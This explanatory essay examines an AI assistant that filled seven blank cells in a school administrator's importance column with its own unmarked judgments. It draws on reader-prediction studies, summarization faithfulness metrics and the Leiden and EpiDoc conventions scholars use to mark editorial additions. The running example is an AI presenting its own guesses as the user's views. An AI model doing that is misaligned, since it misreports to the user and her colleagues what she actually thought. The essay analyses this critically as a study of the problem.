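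Nakayashiki and Watanabe trained a model with only 3 billion parameters on highlights from the platform, and it scored 0.435, or about 70 percent of the way. It also beat a combination of all seven large models on 131 pages that were in none of the earlier datasets, though most of these pages came from websites that also appeared in its training data. For this task, data about the readers helped more than a stronger general model.

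Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, found a similar pattern with clicks. The news site Upworthy had shown visitors different headlines for the same article at random and recorded which ones they clicked. When Jung and An asked the small open model Qwen3-8B which of two headlines it would click, it picked the more successful one in 53.7 percent of 2,892 pairs, where guessing would give 50 percent. It favored headlines phrased as questions, although that phrasing lowered clicks. After training on earlier clicks, the same model got 86.5 percent right. Claude Opus 5.5, without such training, got 72.1 percent right, and a simple classifier based on the words in the headlines got 69.4 percent.

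Those headline figures all describe an audience. In a separate test on news clicks, the trained model only tied with one that had the reader's history in its prompt. So the large gain from training on an audience doesn't automatically carry over to predicting one person, and having that person's history can apparently make up for a lack of training.

Readers differ so much that the typical reader is a poor substitute for a particular one. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026), the median document had 70 sentences, and each reader and each model named 14 as important. Two readers shared 4.1 choices on average, and position and length alone would account for about 3.5 of these. Two leading models shared 8.7. None of the 18 models agreed with readers detectably more than readers agreed with one another. Even the consensus of six readers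 matched a seventh only slightly better than a single reader did.

Part of the difference between models and readers comes from the procedure. The models named their top 14, while readers who had marked more than 14 had 14 of their marks drawn at random. Treating the models the same way removed only half the difference. So if the administrator asked three assistants and all of them called the small sample important, their agreement would be weak evidence that she would too.

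People also disagree about what is important when researchers ask them directly. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, the study that had models write shorter and shorter summaries, had 18 experts rate how important it was for a summary to answer certain questions. The average rank correlation between two experts, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, was 0.60 for meetings, 0.46 for clinical trials, 0.26 for related-work sections in computational linguistics and 0.16 for discussion sections in astrophysics. When the five astrophysicists rated the question of how a study fits into its broader field, two gave it 1 out of 5, the lowest rating, because experts would already know the answer, while another gave it a 4.

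The models were far more consistent. Across five runs, the orders of importance implied by a model's summaries correlated with each other at 0.98 on average. Their correlation with the experts' ratings averaged only 0.24, compared with 0.22 for summaries with randomly selected content. The strongest models agreed more with the experts when asked to rate the questions directly, with GPT-4o reaching 0.53, but these ratings often differed from what the same model kept in its summaries. So if the administrator asks again and gets the same seven entries, she still doesn't know whether the model's ordering resembles hers.

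Newer models may well match experts better than these older ones did, but the experts' own disagreement will still limit them, because no single ranking can match five people who want different things. In *Not Worth Mentioning?*, Zeldes, Conhaim and Levine (2026) found a comparable spread across five summaries of each of 32 texts, even though the summarizers had shared guidelines to stay close to the text. More points appeared in just one of a text's five summaries than in exactly two, three, four or all five.

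### Whether there is an answer to predict

In the highlighting studies, the correct answers exist before anyone tries to predict them. The administrator's seven rows may have no such answers, since she may never have considered those points. If she didn't, a prediction can only be about what she would have said if asked, and that may not have a single answer.

Her judgment of some rows is probably stable. She would likely say that attendance matters no matter when or how she was asked. Her answer about the sample might depend on whether she had just read about another small trial that failed, or on which row she considered first. In that case she would form the judgment only when asked, and might form a different one on another day. Nakayashiki and Watanabe cite a 1961 experiment by Rath, Resnick and Savage in which people selected sentences to represent a text, then made different selections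 when they repeated the task later.

Unstable answers limit how accurate predictions can be. Suppose the administrator would call the sample important on 60 percent of the occasions they might be asked. An assistant that can't tell which occasions those are does best by always predicting "yes", and it will be right 60 percent of the time. More generally, if the probability of a "yes" is *q*, the maximum accuracy is the larger of *q* and 1 − *q*.

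Researchers could estimate this ceiling by asking her twice. Two independent answers to the same row agree with probability *a* = *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is 0.52 in the example. Solving for the ceiling gives:

highest possible accuracy = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) ÷ 2

If she gave the same answer a month later on 80 percent of a long list of points, no such predictor could be right more than about 89 percent of the time on average. The true ceiling is lower if her answers are more stable on some points than on others. It is also lower if she remembers her first answers and repeats them, because that makes her look more consistent than she is.

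Some of the instability would disappear if her request stated a purpose. For example, she might always call the sample important before a board meeting and never before an evening with parents. If the two events were equally likely, an assistant that didn't know which was coming could be right at most half the time, while one that knew could be right every time.

She could also tell the assistant what she generally cares about, but people are not always good at describing this. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people pairs of imaginary emails and asked which one they would rather have AI help them draft. The emails varied in urgency, the effort they took to write, the sender's importance and whether they were routine. Afterward, the participants ranked these four factors by how much each had mattered to them.

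On average, people ranked urgency first, but overall it had no relationship with their choices, and effort was the strongest predictor. They mentioned urgency in 20 percent of the reasons they gave while choosing and in 66 percent of their reflections afterward, so their explanations matched their behavior less well after they had chosen.

Lai and colleagues then compared rules for predicting the 750 choices. Weighting the factors as participants had ranked them gave 57.7 percent accuracy, weighting them equally gave 58.9 percent, and weighting them by their actual influence on choices gave 61.3 percent. Always predicting the more common answer gave 55.2 percent. The differences are small, and the weights based on actual influence had the advantage of coming from participants' choices. The stated rankings were also close, with an average rank of 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort. The low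 accuracy of all the rules may be more striking than the differences between them.

Participants in this experiment misdescribed the pattern in their choices, though they were right about which emails they had picked. The researchers treated those choices as correct. This is a reason to give more weight to the three rows the administrator marked than to a general statement such as "I care about good evidence".

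Any check on a prediction about her also depends on when she answers. People can fail to notice that a choice presented as their own is not the one they made, which psychologists call *choice blindness*. If she reads "I found the small sample important" and agrees, the entry may have produced the judgment it was supposed to predict, so a fair test has to hide the assistant's entries until she has answered. If her answer on a row would change from week to week, a match shows only that the assistant predicted what she thought on the day she was asked.

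## What summarization faithfulness metrics catch and what they miss

Nobody can compare the seven entries with the administrator's own answers until she gives some, but software can check a text against its source right away. Researchers have built many programs for this, called faithfulness metrics, mostly to catch invented facts in summaries. A metric that works as intended could give her finished table a perfect score, even though the assistant supplied seven of its ten judgments.

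### How the metrics work

The basic formula is a share:

faithfulness score = claims the source supports ÷ all claims in the text

If a summary makes eight claims and the source supports six of them, the score is 0.75. Under a stricter rule, a summary passes only if the source supports every claim, so this one would fail. Either way, a program has to decide what the claims are and whether the source supports each one.

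An *entailment model* can be used to check whether a source document supports a summary. The model estimates the probability that one text, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. Here the premise is the source document, and the hypothesis is the summary or one sentence of it. *PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) counts the hypothesis as supported if the probability is above 0.5. If an article reports that attendance rose during a trial, the model should give a high probability to "attendance improved" and a low one to "attendance fell".

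Question-answering metrics use two programs. One reads the summary and writes questions that the summary answers. The other answers the same questions from the source, and the score is the share of answers that match. Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025) point out in *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* that this score depends on the quality of both programs. A badly chosen question can miss the error. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) describe an example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, where a summary included unsupported details about an actor and a stolen caravan. The generated question was who had said he was locked in a caravan. The article and the summary gave the same name, so the check found no error. In their tests, question-answering scores had a correlation of 0.04 with human judgments of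 faithfulness, compared with 0.43 for entailment scores.

Other metrics split a text into small claims and verify each one. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that some airlines consider weather and labor problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. The sentence contains four claims, because the airlines' view and the experts' disagreement each apply to both weather and labor. In the source, an expert accepts the airlines' excuse about weather but not about labor. The claim that experts disagree about weather is therefore unsupported, which makes the whole sentence unsupported.

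The MiniCheck model itself does the verifying. It takes a document *d* and a claim *c* and returns a score *M*(*d*, *c*) between 0 and 1, where anything above 0.5 means "supported". A claim can have several documents, and it passes if at least one of them supports it:

support for *c* = the highest *M*(*d*, *c*) among the documents assigned to *c*

MiniCheck's developers trained it partly on documents that GPT-4 had written so that a fact followed only from two sentences taken together. They also made versions with one of the two sentences missing, so that the model would learn to look for both. On their benchmark, splitting sentences into smaller claims raised GPT-4's accuracy by 0.3 points, lowered that of the best MiniCheck model by 1.4, and multiplied the cost by two to four. MiniCheck therefore usually checks whole sentences.

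The simplest method is to give a general-purpose language model the source and the summary and ask it whether the source supports everything in the summary, with the answer given as yes or no or as a rating from 1 to 5. Malin and colleagues find that these judges usually match human judgments better than other metrics do. They can be expensive, though. Checking the 13,000 claims in MiniCheck's benchmark cost $107 with GPT-4 and 24 cents with the best MiniCheck model, which was almost as accurate.

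### Scoring the administrator's table

Suppose the administrator copied all ten points correctly. A metric that checks those points against the article will give a score of 10 out of 10. That score correctly reflects how accurately the table describes the article, but it doesn't cover the importance column.

Whether a metric counts the column depends on how it extracts claims. A bare "yes" is not a sentence, and it gets its meaning from the heading "important to me" and from whose table it is. MiniCheck checks each sentence in isolation. *MiniCheck* discusses a preliminary step, decontextualization, that rewrites a sentence to stand alone. The step didn't improve accuracy on the benchmark, though the developers expect it to matter elsewhere. It matters in her table because without it there is no claim about her to check.

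With this step, the row about the sample yields at least four claims: the sample was small, one school can't tell us much, the administrator found the small sample important, and she found it important because one school can't tell us much. A metric that extracts only the first two doesn't check the claims about the administrator against her record.

The source matters as much as the extraction. If one counts only the ten points and the ten importance marks and leaves out the reasons, a checker that made no mistakes would give these results:

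| Claims | Source | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Ten points | Article | 10 of 10 |
| Ten points and ten marks | Article | 10 of 20 |
| Ten points and ten marks | Article and user's record together | 13 of 20 |
| Ten marks | User's record | 3 of 10 |

The second result isn't a useful warning because the checker, with only the article to go on, rejects all ten marks, including the three she made herself. In the third result, the checker accepts her three marks and rejects the assistant's seven, but the score counts these marks together with the facts. If the assistant added two more correct facts to every row, the score would rise from 13 of 20 (65 percent) to 33 of 40 (about 83 percent), even though the notes would still contain the seven judgments the assistant supplied.

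The remedy is to score each claim against the material that could support it and to report a separate score for each source. Her table then gets 10 out of 10 for claims about the article and 3 out of 10 for claims about her. This doesn't require a new kind of metric, because MiniCheck's setup already allows each claim to have its own documents, and MirageBench checks claims about its invented users against what those users said.

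A checker should keep the article and the administrator's notes separate, because under MiniCheck's rule an additional document can only help a claim pass. If the article quotes a researcher who calls the small sample "an important limitation", the checker might accept the quotation as support for "the administrator found the small sample important". Likewise, if the administrator had copied the number of pupils wrongly into her list of ten points, her notes would support the mistake.

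The check also has to use her record as it stood before the assistant filled in the blanks. If someone runs it a month later with the finished column as "the user's notes", all ten marks will pass.

### Additions that sound right

A text can fail such a check by contradicting its source or by adding to it. Maynez and colleagues called the first kind an *intrinsic hallucination*, in which a summary misrepresents information from the document. An *extrinsic hallucination* adds information that a reader couldn't infer from the document. One article they examined was about the race for mayor of London, in which Sadiq Khan was a candidate. One summary misrepresented the article by calling him a former mayor. Another added that the election was in 2016, which was true but not in the article.

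"On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization" (2020) reports a human evaluation of one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles by four systems of the time. Between 73 and 79 percent of each system's summaries contained at least one hallucination, and most of the hallucinations added information that wasn't in the article. The journalists' summaries did no better, at 77 percent, because journalists also draw on what they already know. But more than 90 percent of the systems' additions were wrong.

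The assistant's "yes" for the small sample is an addition to the administrator's record, while changing her "yes" for the bus costs to "no" would be a contradiction. Many newer checkers, including MiniCheck, label both "unsupported". That is probably best for her purposes, since both misreport what she thought, and she would more easily notice a change to something she wrote than an addition where she wrote nothing.

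The older distinction came with a more tolerant view of additions. Maynez and colleagues accepted them if they were true and improved the summary, and let annotators check them on Wikipedia or Google. This is sensible for the date of an election, but not for what the administrator thought of the sample, which annotators can't look up.

Some additions have indirect support. *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization* (Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad, 2024) examined summaries that GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, wrote of everyday conversations. In one conversation, Greg tells Betsy that he has to work late, and they argue about which of them will pick up Johnny from kindergarten. GPT-4's summary called Johnny "their son". Neither of them says so, though it's a reasonable guess. The paper calls this a *circumstantial inference*, a conclusion drawn from circumstantial rather than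 direct evidence in the conversation. Such inferences made up about 38 percent of the two models' errors but only 1 percent of those by BART, an older summarizer.

They argue that such inferences can be appropriate in casual conversation, because people leave out what they both know. The stakes are higher if a doctor talks about blood sugar and the summary of the appointment lists the patient as having diabetes.

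The metrics tested performed poorly on the language models' summaries. They were scored by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of faithful texts a checker accepts and the share of unfaithful texts it rejects. A checker that accepts everything scores 50 percent. The question-answering and entailment metrics scored between 40 and 50 percent, no better than chance. Asking ChatGPT directly whether a summary was consistent with the conversation scored 60 percent. Using a separate prompt for each type of error, then checking every suspicious phrase again, scored up to 70 percent. Current models would probably be better checkers, but the summaries they write may also contain subtler inferences.

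One of the rows the administrator left open concerns the school's plans for a second trial. Her note that parents' working hours "sank our last attempt" suggests that her district might try again, in which case those plans could interest her. A perceptive colleague would notice this clue, but it doesn't show that she found the plans important, and a strict check against her record should reject that claim. The assistant actually marked the row unimportant.

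### How far to trust the scores

The two-source check is only as reliable as the checker's decisions on individual claims. On MiniCheck's benchmark, which combines ten sets of human-labeled claims, the best MiniCheck model reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7 percent and GPT-4 reached 75.3 percent. Plain accuracy would be misleading here, because a checker that accepted all twenty claims in the administrator's table would get thirteen right, or 65 percent, without catching any of the supplied judgments.

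Balanced accuracy can also hide large differences between checkers. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, re-evaluated five checkers on an expanded version of the benchmark with 11 datasets, which they divided into 14. The two best, GPT-4 Turbo and a larger MiniCheck model, averaged 76.2 and 77.4 percent, but on five of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either model were flagged by both. On a set of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68 percent of the supported claims and rejected 53 percent of the unsupported claims, while the MiniCheck model's rates were nearly the reverse.

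Such differences also affect the scores of the systems that the checkers grade. On summaries of media interviews, all five checkers had a balanced accuracy of 68 to 72 percent, but GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the remaining room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, while one of the smaller MiniCheck models overestimated it by 11.2. Someone choosing between two assistants could reach a different conclusion depending on which checker they used. Godbole and Jia recommend comparing a checker's decisions with human ones before relying on it for any new kind of material, and a table of personal judgments is new material for these checkers.

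The checkers also relied heavily on shared wording. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that reused the most phrases from the source. They were also more likely to reject supported claims that were worded differently. In the administrator's table, "I found the small sample important" probably repeats the article's words except in the part about her, so a checker that has only the article may well accept it. A fair paraphrase of something she did write could also fail.

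Many metrics also can't process a whole book or the transcript of a long meeting at once. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) used a common workaround in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*. For each sentence of a summary, a program finds the most similar sentences in the source and adds a few neighboring sentences to each. The metric scores the summary sentence against each of these passages and keeps the highest score. The summary's overall score is the average of these highest scores.

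In one study, GPT-4o rewrote summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers in seven ways meant to leave the facts unchanged, such as simplifying sentences or replacing words with synonyms. A reliable metric should give the rewritten summary about the same score. The scores from all six metrics tested changed to some extent. MiniCheck's were among the steadier ones, but it had trouble with logically equivalent negations, especially in the court judgments.

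The metrics' scores also depended on the amount of context. On the court judgments, adding two neighboring sentences on each side raised the average AlignScore for the same summaries from 0.36 to 0.64, and the average MiniCheck score from 0.47 to 0.60. Mujahid and colleagues had no human labels for these texts, so their results show that the scores are unstable but not which scores are right. Some of the rewriting may also have changed the facts by accident. Still, a figure like "60 percent supported" is hard to interpret without knowing the settings that produced it.

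Human labels, the usual standard for judging the metrics, also have a weakness. Most benchmarks collect one verdict on a whole summary, on the assumption that people call it faithful only if every sentence is. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested this assumption on four benchmarks. They had five language models judge each sentence separately, then combined the results by taking either the minimum, so that one bad sentence fails the summary, or the mean, which gives partial credit. A summary with one bad sentence out of three gets 0 by the first method and 0.67 by the second.

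On two of the benchmarks, the human verdicts correlated better with the mean than with the minimum for all five models. On the other two, the mean did better for three of the five. Zhang and colleagues checked 492 sentences by hand and found the models' error rates too low to explain this pattern, even though one false alarm is enough to reduce the minimum to zero. They also reviewed 78 sentences from summaries that people had called faithful but in which all five models had flagged at least one sentence. Of those 78 sentences, 61 were unsupported.

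People seem to accept a text that is mostly right. Someone asked for a single verdict on the administrator's table would see ten correct facts and three genuine marks, and might well pass it. A metric that closely matches such verdicts may be well regarded because it is equally lenient. This is another reason to score the marks separately and list the ones that fail instead of averaging them into one score.

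### Metrics that include the reader

A summary can be entirely faithful to an article and still leave out what a particular reader needs. Some researchers have tried to measure how well a summary suits its reader, which is closer to what the administrator's column is about.

Vansh and colleagues proposed a metric called EGISES in 2023. It starts from the idea that if two readers want different summaries of the same article, a personalized system should give them different summaries. Dasgupta, Chander and colleagues (2024), in *PerSEval*, define the underlying quantity, which they call the degree of responsiveness. For one reader, it is

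responsiveness = average of min(*X*, *Y*) ÷ max(*X*, *Y*) over the other readers

where *X* is the difference between the summaries that the two readers wrote themselves and *Y* is the difference between the summaries that the system wrote for them. The full formula also weights both differences by how far the summaries are from the document. EGISES is 1 minus the average responsiveness, so lower is better.

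Suppose the administrator and a teacher each fill in the importance column themselves and disagree on six of the ten rows. If the assistant's columns for them disagree on three rows, the unweighted responsiveness is 3 ÷ 6, or 0.5. If the assistant's columns disagree on six rows, the score is a perfect 1. But the score would also be 1 if the assistant gave each person the other's column.

Dasgupta and colleagues make the same objection with two readers of war news, Alice and Bob. She follows the suffering of civilians, and he follows the fighting. A system that gives her a summary about the prime minister and him one about protests has responded to the difference between them, yet neither gets what they wanted. Their own metric, PerSEval, multiplies responsiveness by a factor between 0 and 1:

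PerSEval = responsiveness × accuracy factor

The factor stays near 1 if the system's summaries are close to the ones the readers wrote. It falls toward 0 if even the best summary of a document is far from the one its reader wrote, or if the system does much worse for some readers than for others. On ten news summarizers, PerSEval's scores had a correlation of 0.73 with human judgment.

Both metrics need a version that the reader wrote. The news dataset behind these results has one because its participants wrote their own headlines, about four per article. A developer could use PerSEval in the same way to compare assistants, with people who had already filled in their own columns. PerSEval can't check the administrator's seven rows, because she asked the assistant to write the column it would need from her for comparison.

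For *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 readers, including researchers, nurses and students, who described their background and then asked questions from their own work. For each question, each of two language models summarized the same ten abstracts twice, once with the reader's profile and once without it. The reader then compared the four summaries in pairs. In total, readers made 420 comparisons over 140 questions.

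The researchers then tested whether common metrics preferred the same summaries as the readers. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Traditional metrics averaged 0.05. Metrics that used a language model as judge averaged −0.02 with Prometheus-7B and −0.09 with Llama-3.3-70B. The best single result was 0.17. FActScore, which splits a summary into claims and verifies them as MiniCheck does, scored −0.01 with one judge and 0.05 with the other.

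Some of these results are less damning than they look. Several traditional metrics compare a summary with a reference summary, but the researchers had none, so they used the titles of the retrieved papers instead. Both judge models are also well behind current ones. FActScore measures support, and a reader has no particular reason to prefer the better supported of two summaries if the other one answers the question.

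Cachola and colleagues also built two metrics for this purpose. *Persona Precision* is the share of a summary's claims that a language model labels as relevant to the reader, given the reader's profile and question. For *Persona Recall*, the model lists what such a reader would need to know, and the score is the share of those items the summary covers. Neither did better than the other metrics, with alphas between −0.15 and −0.09.

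When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote both summaries, the odds that readers preferred the one written with their profile were 1.86 to 1, though the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.01 to 3.42. So a model may be able to make some use of a profile when writing, even though the metrics did not detect the benefit. The researchers attribute the metrics' failure partly to treating every need as equally important and partly to assuming that the model's idea of what a reader needs matches the reader's own.

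That assumption would be a particular problem for the administrator's column. A judge model given only the fact that she runs a school would probably rate attendance as relevant to her, and the assistant may have written "yes" in that row for the same reason. The metric would then score the assistant's guess about her against the judge model's guess.

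## How scholarly editors mark what they add to another person's text

A checker can identify the seven supplied judgments only if someone has kept the administrator's own marks separate from the finished column. Editors of ancient texts have long had a similar problem. An editor who publishes a broken inscription often has to fill its gaps so that readers can follow it, but historians who use the text need to know which words are on the stone.

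Dow (1969) estimates in *Conventions in Editing* that the average Greek inscription, excluding column-shaped gravestones, has lost more than half of its text. Dow thinks restoring the missing letters is usually the editor's hardest task after giving an accurate version of what survives.

### One line from the stone to the page

In September 1931, scholars of papyri at a congress in Leiden agreed on a common set of signs for this work. Editors of inscriptions and papyri widely adopted these *Leiden conventions* over the next fifteen years. According to van Nijf's *Epigraphic sigla* (2021), the main signs include these:

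| Sign | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `[abc]` | Lost letters that the editor restores |
| `[...]` | Lost letters that the editor does not restore, with one dot for each |
| `[---]` | An unrestored loss of unknown length |
| `a(bc)` | An abbreviation that the editor writes out |
| `<abc>` | Letters that the scribe left out by mistake and the editor adds |
| `{abc}` | Letters that the editor considers mistaken and superfluous |
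| `ạ` | A damaged or unclear letter that is ambiguous out of context |
| `vac.` | Space left empty on the stone or page |

EpiDoc, a set of guidelines for encoding inscriptions and papyri as data, includes the short Latin line `Au[g(usti) Lici]nia`. An editor could arrive at it in four steps:

1. The stone shows AV, then a break, then NIA. (Roman stonecutters used V for both *u* and *v*.)
2. The editor measures the break and estimates that it held five letters: `Au[.....]nia`.
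3. The editor restores the letters G and LICI, which give a common abbreviation and a woman's name: `Au[g Lici]nia`.
4. The editor writes out the abbreviation as *Augusti*, "of Augustus": `Au[g(usti) Lici]nia`.

A reader can undo these steps. Removing everything in brackets leaves *Au* and *nia*, the only letters that survive. Removing only the part in round brackets, *usti*, leaves *Aug Licinia*, which is what the editor thinks the stonecutter carved.

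The brackets don't show how well supported the restoration is, though. The name Antonia also has four letters before *nia*, so it would fit the break about as well. To choose Licinia, the editor needs other evidence, such as a second inscription that mentions her, but the printed line would look the same if the editor had guessed.

Dow wants editors to put a dot under every letter that the surviving strokes don't identify by themselves, even if the rest of the word leaves only one possibility, because he thinks editors shouldn't decide for their readers when the context is decisive. The dots let readers see which letters the editor worked out rather than saw.

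Readers also have to know which system an edition uses. In editions of Greek inscriptions, pointed brackets regularly marked deletions for most of the century before Leiden, and afterward they usually marked additions. In critical editions of manuscripts, square brackets can mark text the editor wants to delete, according to the University of Helsinki's *Abbreviations and editorial signs*.

### The same decisions as data

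A digital edition can store more about each decision than brackets show. The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI) maintains general rules for marking up texts in the computer format XML, and EpiDoc adapts them to inscriptions and papyri. EpiDoc encodes the name in the line above as `<supplied reason="lost">Lici</supplied>nia`.

The `supplied` element contains whatever the editor restores. The word before the name also needs `abbr` for the abbreviation and `ex` for the letters the editor adds to write it out. The data has two `supplied` elements for the printed line's single pair of square brackets because the loss runs across two words.

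An editor can attach further facts to a supplement as attributes:

| Attribute | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `reason` | Why the text is missing | `lost`, `illegible`, `omitted` |
| `cert` | How certain the editor is | `low` |
| `source` | Another copy that supports the wording | `AM 152 fol., 76ra` |
| `resp` | The person responsible | `NN` |

In an example from the Text Encoding Initiative's *Supplied text*, the scribe of an Old Norse manuscript left out the word *mundu* ("would"), and an editor supplies it from another manuscript. Anyone who doubts the word can look up that manuscript and knows who decided to add it.

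Under the same guidance, editors should use `supplied` only when they can reconstruct the missing text "with some degree of certainty". Otherwise they record a gap, with a reason and a length, as in `<gap reason="damage" extent="7"/>`. UNFDHI's *Doubts, Comments and Editorial Additions*, the policy of a digital archive, uses a similar standard of "reasonable certainty". Neither sets a minimum probability, so two careful editors can disagree about whether to supply Licinia or record a gap.

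An editor who can recover only part of a lost passage can combine the two. EpiDoc stores a `supplied` element followed by a `gap`, and the printed text shows `[abc ...]`. EpiDoc's *Editorial restoration* also has an example of a low-certainty restoration, which is printed with a question mark inside the brackets. A gap in the administrator's column looks like unfinished work, although it is a respectable entry in an edition.

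### Apparatus and silent changes

The *critical apparatus* is the set of notes in a scholarly edition that record variant readings, conjectures and who is responsible for them. An entry for the line above might read "Lici- Smith, Anto- Jones", meaning that Smith restored one name and Jones the other. A reader who prefers Antonia can then see that Jones proposed it.

Menota's *Altered, corrected and unreadable text* (2008), a chapter of a handbook on encoding medieval Nordic manuscripts, describes a related custom in which the editor puts an asterisk before a corrected word and gives the original form in a footnote. Dow helped draft a 1961 agreement among scholars of Bronze Age Greek tablets on two ways to handle a restoration that is merely possible. The editor can print it with a small question mark and comment on it in the apparatus, or leave the space blank and put the whole suggestion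 in the apparatus.

Editors also make changes that they don't mark one by one. Ancient texts mostly had no accents and little punctuation or word division, and a page that flagged every added comma would be hard to read, so editors state a policy once. According to IRT2009's *Epigraphic Conventions*, this online edition of inscriptions from Roman Libya follows Leiden with a few modifications for the web and generally leaves out punctuation, except in some verse and literary prose.

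The Menota handbook also lists what happens to each kind of mark in three versions of a text. The facsimile version stays closest to the manuscript, the diplomatic version marks the editor's supplements, and the normalized version includes the same supplements without marks. This is honest, because the handbook states the rule and the marked version remains available. But someone who copies a sentence from the normalized version also copies any words the editor added, with nothing to show that they are additions.

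An assistant could reasonably follow a similar policy for small changes, telling the administrator once that it corrects spelling and expands abbreviations. She would lose little if it didn't mark each one. The policy wouldn't work for judgments, because if the assistant said only that some entries in the importance column were its own, a colleague still wouldn't know which of the seven yeses to discount.

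### Lost text and unwritten space

Many Roman epitaphs begin with the letters D M, short for a dedication to the spirits of the dead. If the stonecutter left a space between the letters, the editor prints `D (vac.) M`, as the Ashmolean Museum's *Epigraphic conventions* show. The abbreviation stands for *vacat*, "it is empty", and means that the surface survives and nobody carved anything there. An editor who printed `D [...] M` would be claiming that three letters had disappeared.

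Dow's version of the system allows finer distinctions. If the surface is gone but the editor thinks the stonecutter had left a blank, the editor can restore the blank by putting its sign inside square brackets. If the stone is too worn to show whether it ever had letters, the editor can print shading to leave the question open.

The administrator's seven rows correspond to the `vacat`. The cells are intact and she wrote nothing in them, so no text is missing. Calling the assistant's work "restoring" or "recovering" her judgments wrongly implies that the page once had the entries. If a software fault had cut one of her notes to "expect the sa", an assistant could restore it as "expect the sa[me here]". Her current opinion of the union would not affect whether that restoration was correct, and it could be checked against an old backup.

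When editors can establish what a scribe meant to write, they add words the scribe accidentally left out. In one of Dow's examples, a stonecutter carved ANPATROU and the editor prints `An<ti>patrou`, "of Antipatros". The intended name is clear because the father and son in that line appear in other inscriptions. The administrator's empty rows could be seen as similar omissions, since she may have meant to fill them in and run out of time. But her intention to finish the column wouldn't determine whether the row about the sample should be "yes" or "no".

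She may also have judged the sample important as she read and not written it down. Even then, no text was lost, and the blank is no evidence of what her judgment was.

Later readers sometimes wrote in medieval manuscripts, which is a closer parallel to what the assistant did. Menota uses a different element, `add`, for writing added to the manuscript itself, with an attribute that names the "hand", meaning the person who wrote it. One of the suggested values for the position of an addition marks words written in a space the scribe had left empty. Menota warns that people often use `add` by mistake for an editor's supplements. It also advises that the diplomatic and normalized versions should normally leave out additions by later hands. An edition of the administrator's notes that followed this advice would have seven blanks.

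### The administrator's column in an editor's hands

Following the 1961 agreement, an editor could keep the column as she left it and put the assistant's suggestions in separate notes. Four of the ten rows would look like this:

| Point in the article | Important to me | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Extra buses | Yes. We have the same contract. | |
| Small sample | (vac.) | Assistant: perhaps yes, because one school can't tell us much. Based on the article only. |
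| Plans for a second trial | (vac.) | Assistant: perhaps no. But her note "this sank our last attempt" could point the other way. |
| Minister's comment | (vac.) | Assistant: perhaps no. Nothing in her notes bears on this. |

In TEI, the row about the sample could have this form:

```
<cell><space/></cell>
<note resp="assistant" cert="low" source="article">Perhaps yes: one school can't tell us much.</note>
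```

If she wanted the entry in the column itself, `<add hand="assistant" place="inline">Yes</add>` would still be accurate, but `<supplied reason="lost">Yes</supplied>` would wrongly indicate that she had once written something there.

If she had written that anything affecting attendance matters to her, the note for the attendance row could cite that remark as its source and give a higher certainty. It would still be a note, because she would not have filled in the row herself, even though her remark supports a conclusion about her.

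The marked table is longer and less pleasant to read than the one the assistant produced. Dow anticipated a similar complaint from editors who didn't want their texts to be full of question marks, and replied that such editors would rather mislead many readers than spoil the look of a page. As a compromise, he suggested a plain heading that calls all the restorations in a text conjectural. That would suit a column the assistant had filled in entirely, but not one where three entries are the administrator's own.

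### How the marks fail

Square brackets mark the editor's additions but don't show how well supported they are, and epigraphers have disagreed about what may go inside them. Johannes Kirchner, who edited many Athenian inscriptions, tried to restore only what was certain. B. D. Meritt argued in 1940 for more freedom. He thought readers follow and test an interpretation more easily when it is written as a continuous text, and that the brackets keep them from mistaking it for what is on the stone. His colleague M. F. McGregor added that tentative restorations prompt other scholars to propose better ones.

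Dow objected that this leaves readers to find out for themselves which restorations are sound. One of his examples comes from the edition by Meritt and colleagues of the Athenian tribute lists, which recorded payments by allied cities. For one year in the 440s BC, the editors restored eighteen lines of cities and amounts, although no letter or numeral of those lines survives on the stone. They argued that the same cities usually paid similar sums in other years.

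He distinguishes such restorations from clerical ones. If an editor completes a routine phrase that occurs in hundreds of decrees, a mistake does little harm, because no historical fact depends on it. An editor who restores a payment asserts that people did something, and a drought, an epidemic or local unrest could have changed what they paid that year. By this test, the assistant's "yes" for the small sample is a restoration of fact. Because people like the administrator usually react in a certain way, the assistant asserted that she did too.

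Dow himself once restored fourteen whole lines of an inscription just to estimate the height of the stone, and a reviewer objected that he hadn't labeled them clearly enough as conjecture. Fragments found later showed that the restoration was two lines too long, since the original left out some of the usual phrases.

Bracketed guesses can also make readers distrust good restorations. Dow mentions a historian who used the tribute lists but accepted only what was on the stone.

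The marks are also easy to lose. In an encyclopedia article of 1909, J. Oehler quoted two inscriptions as mentioning "elected" overseers of the courts and left out the brackets. An earlier editor had supplied every letter of the Greek word for "elected" except the last. Oehler cited another scholar in support of this restoration, but that scholar had explicitly rejected it. Dow thought the overseers probably were elected, but knew of no specific evidence.

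Ernst Badian's 1989 article "History from 'Square Brackets'" gave a name to the larger problem of historians using editors' restorations as evidence. Badian (1993) restated the argument in *Alexander and Philippi*, a reply to the historian N. G. L. Hammond about a damaged inscription. The inscription concerns an embassy from the city of Philippi to Alexander the Great. Some scholars restored the title "king" in a gap before Alexander's name because they believed that official texts of the time normally gave the ruler of Macedon that title. Hammond called this restoration "almost certain".

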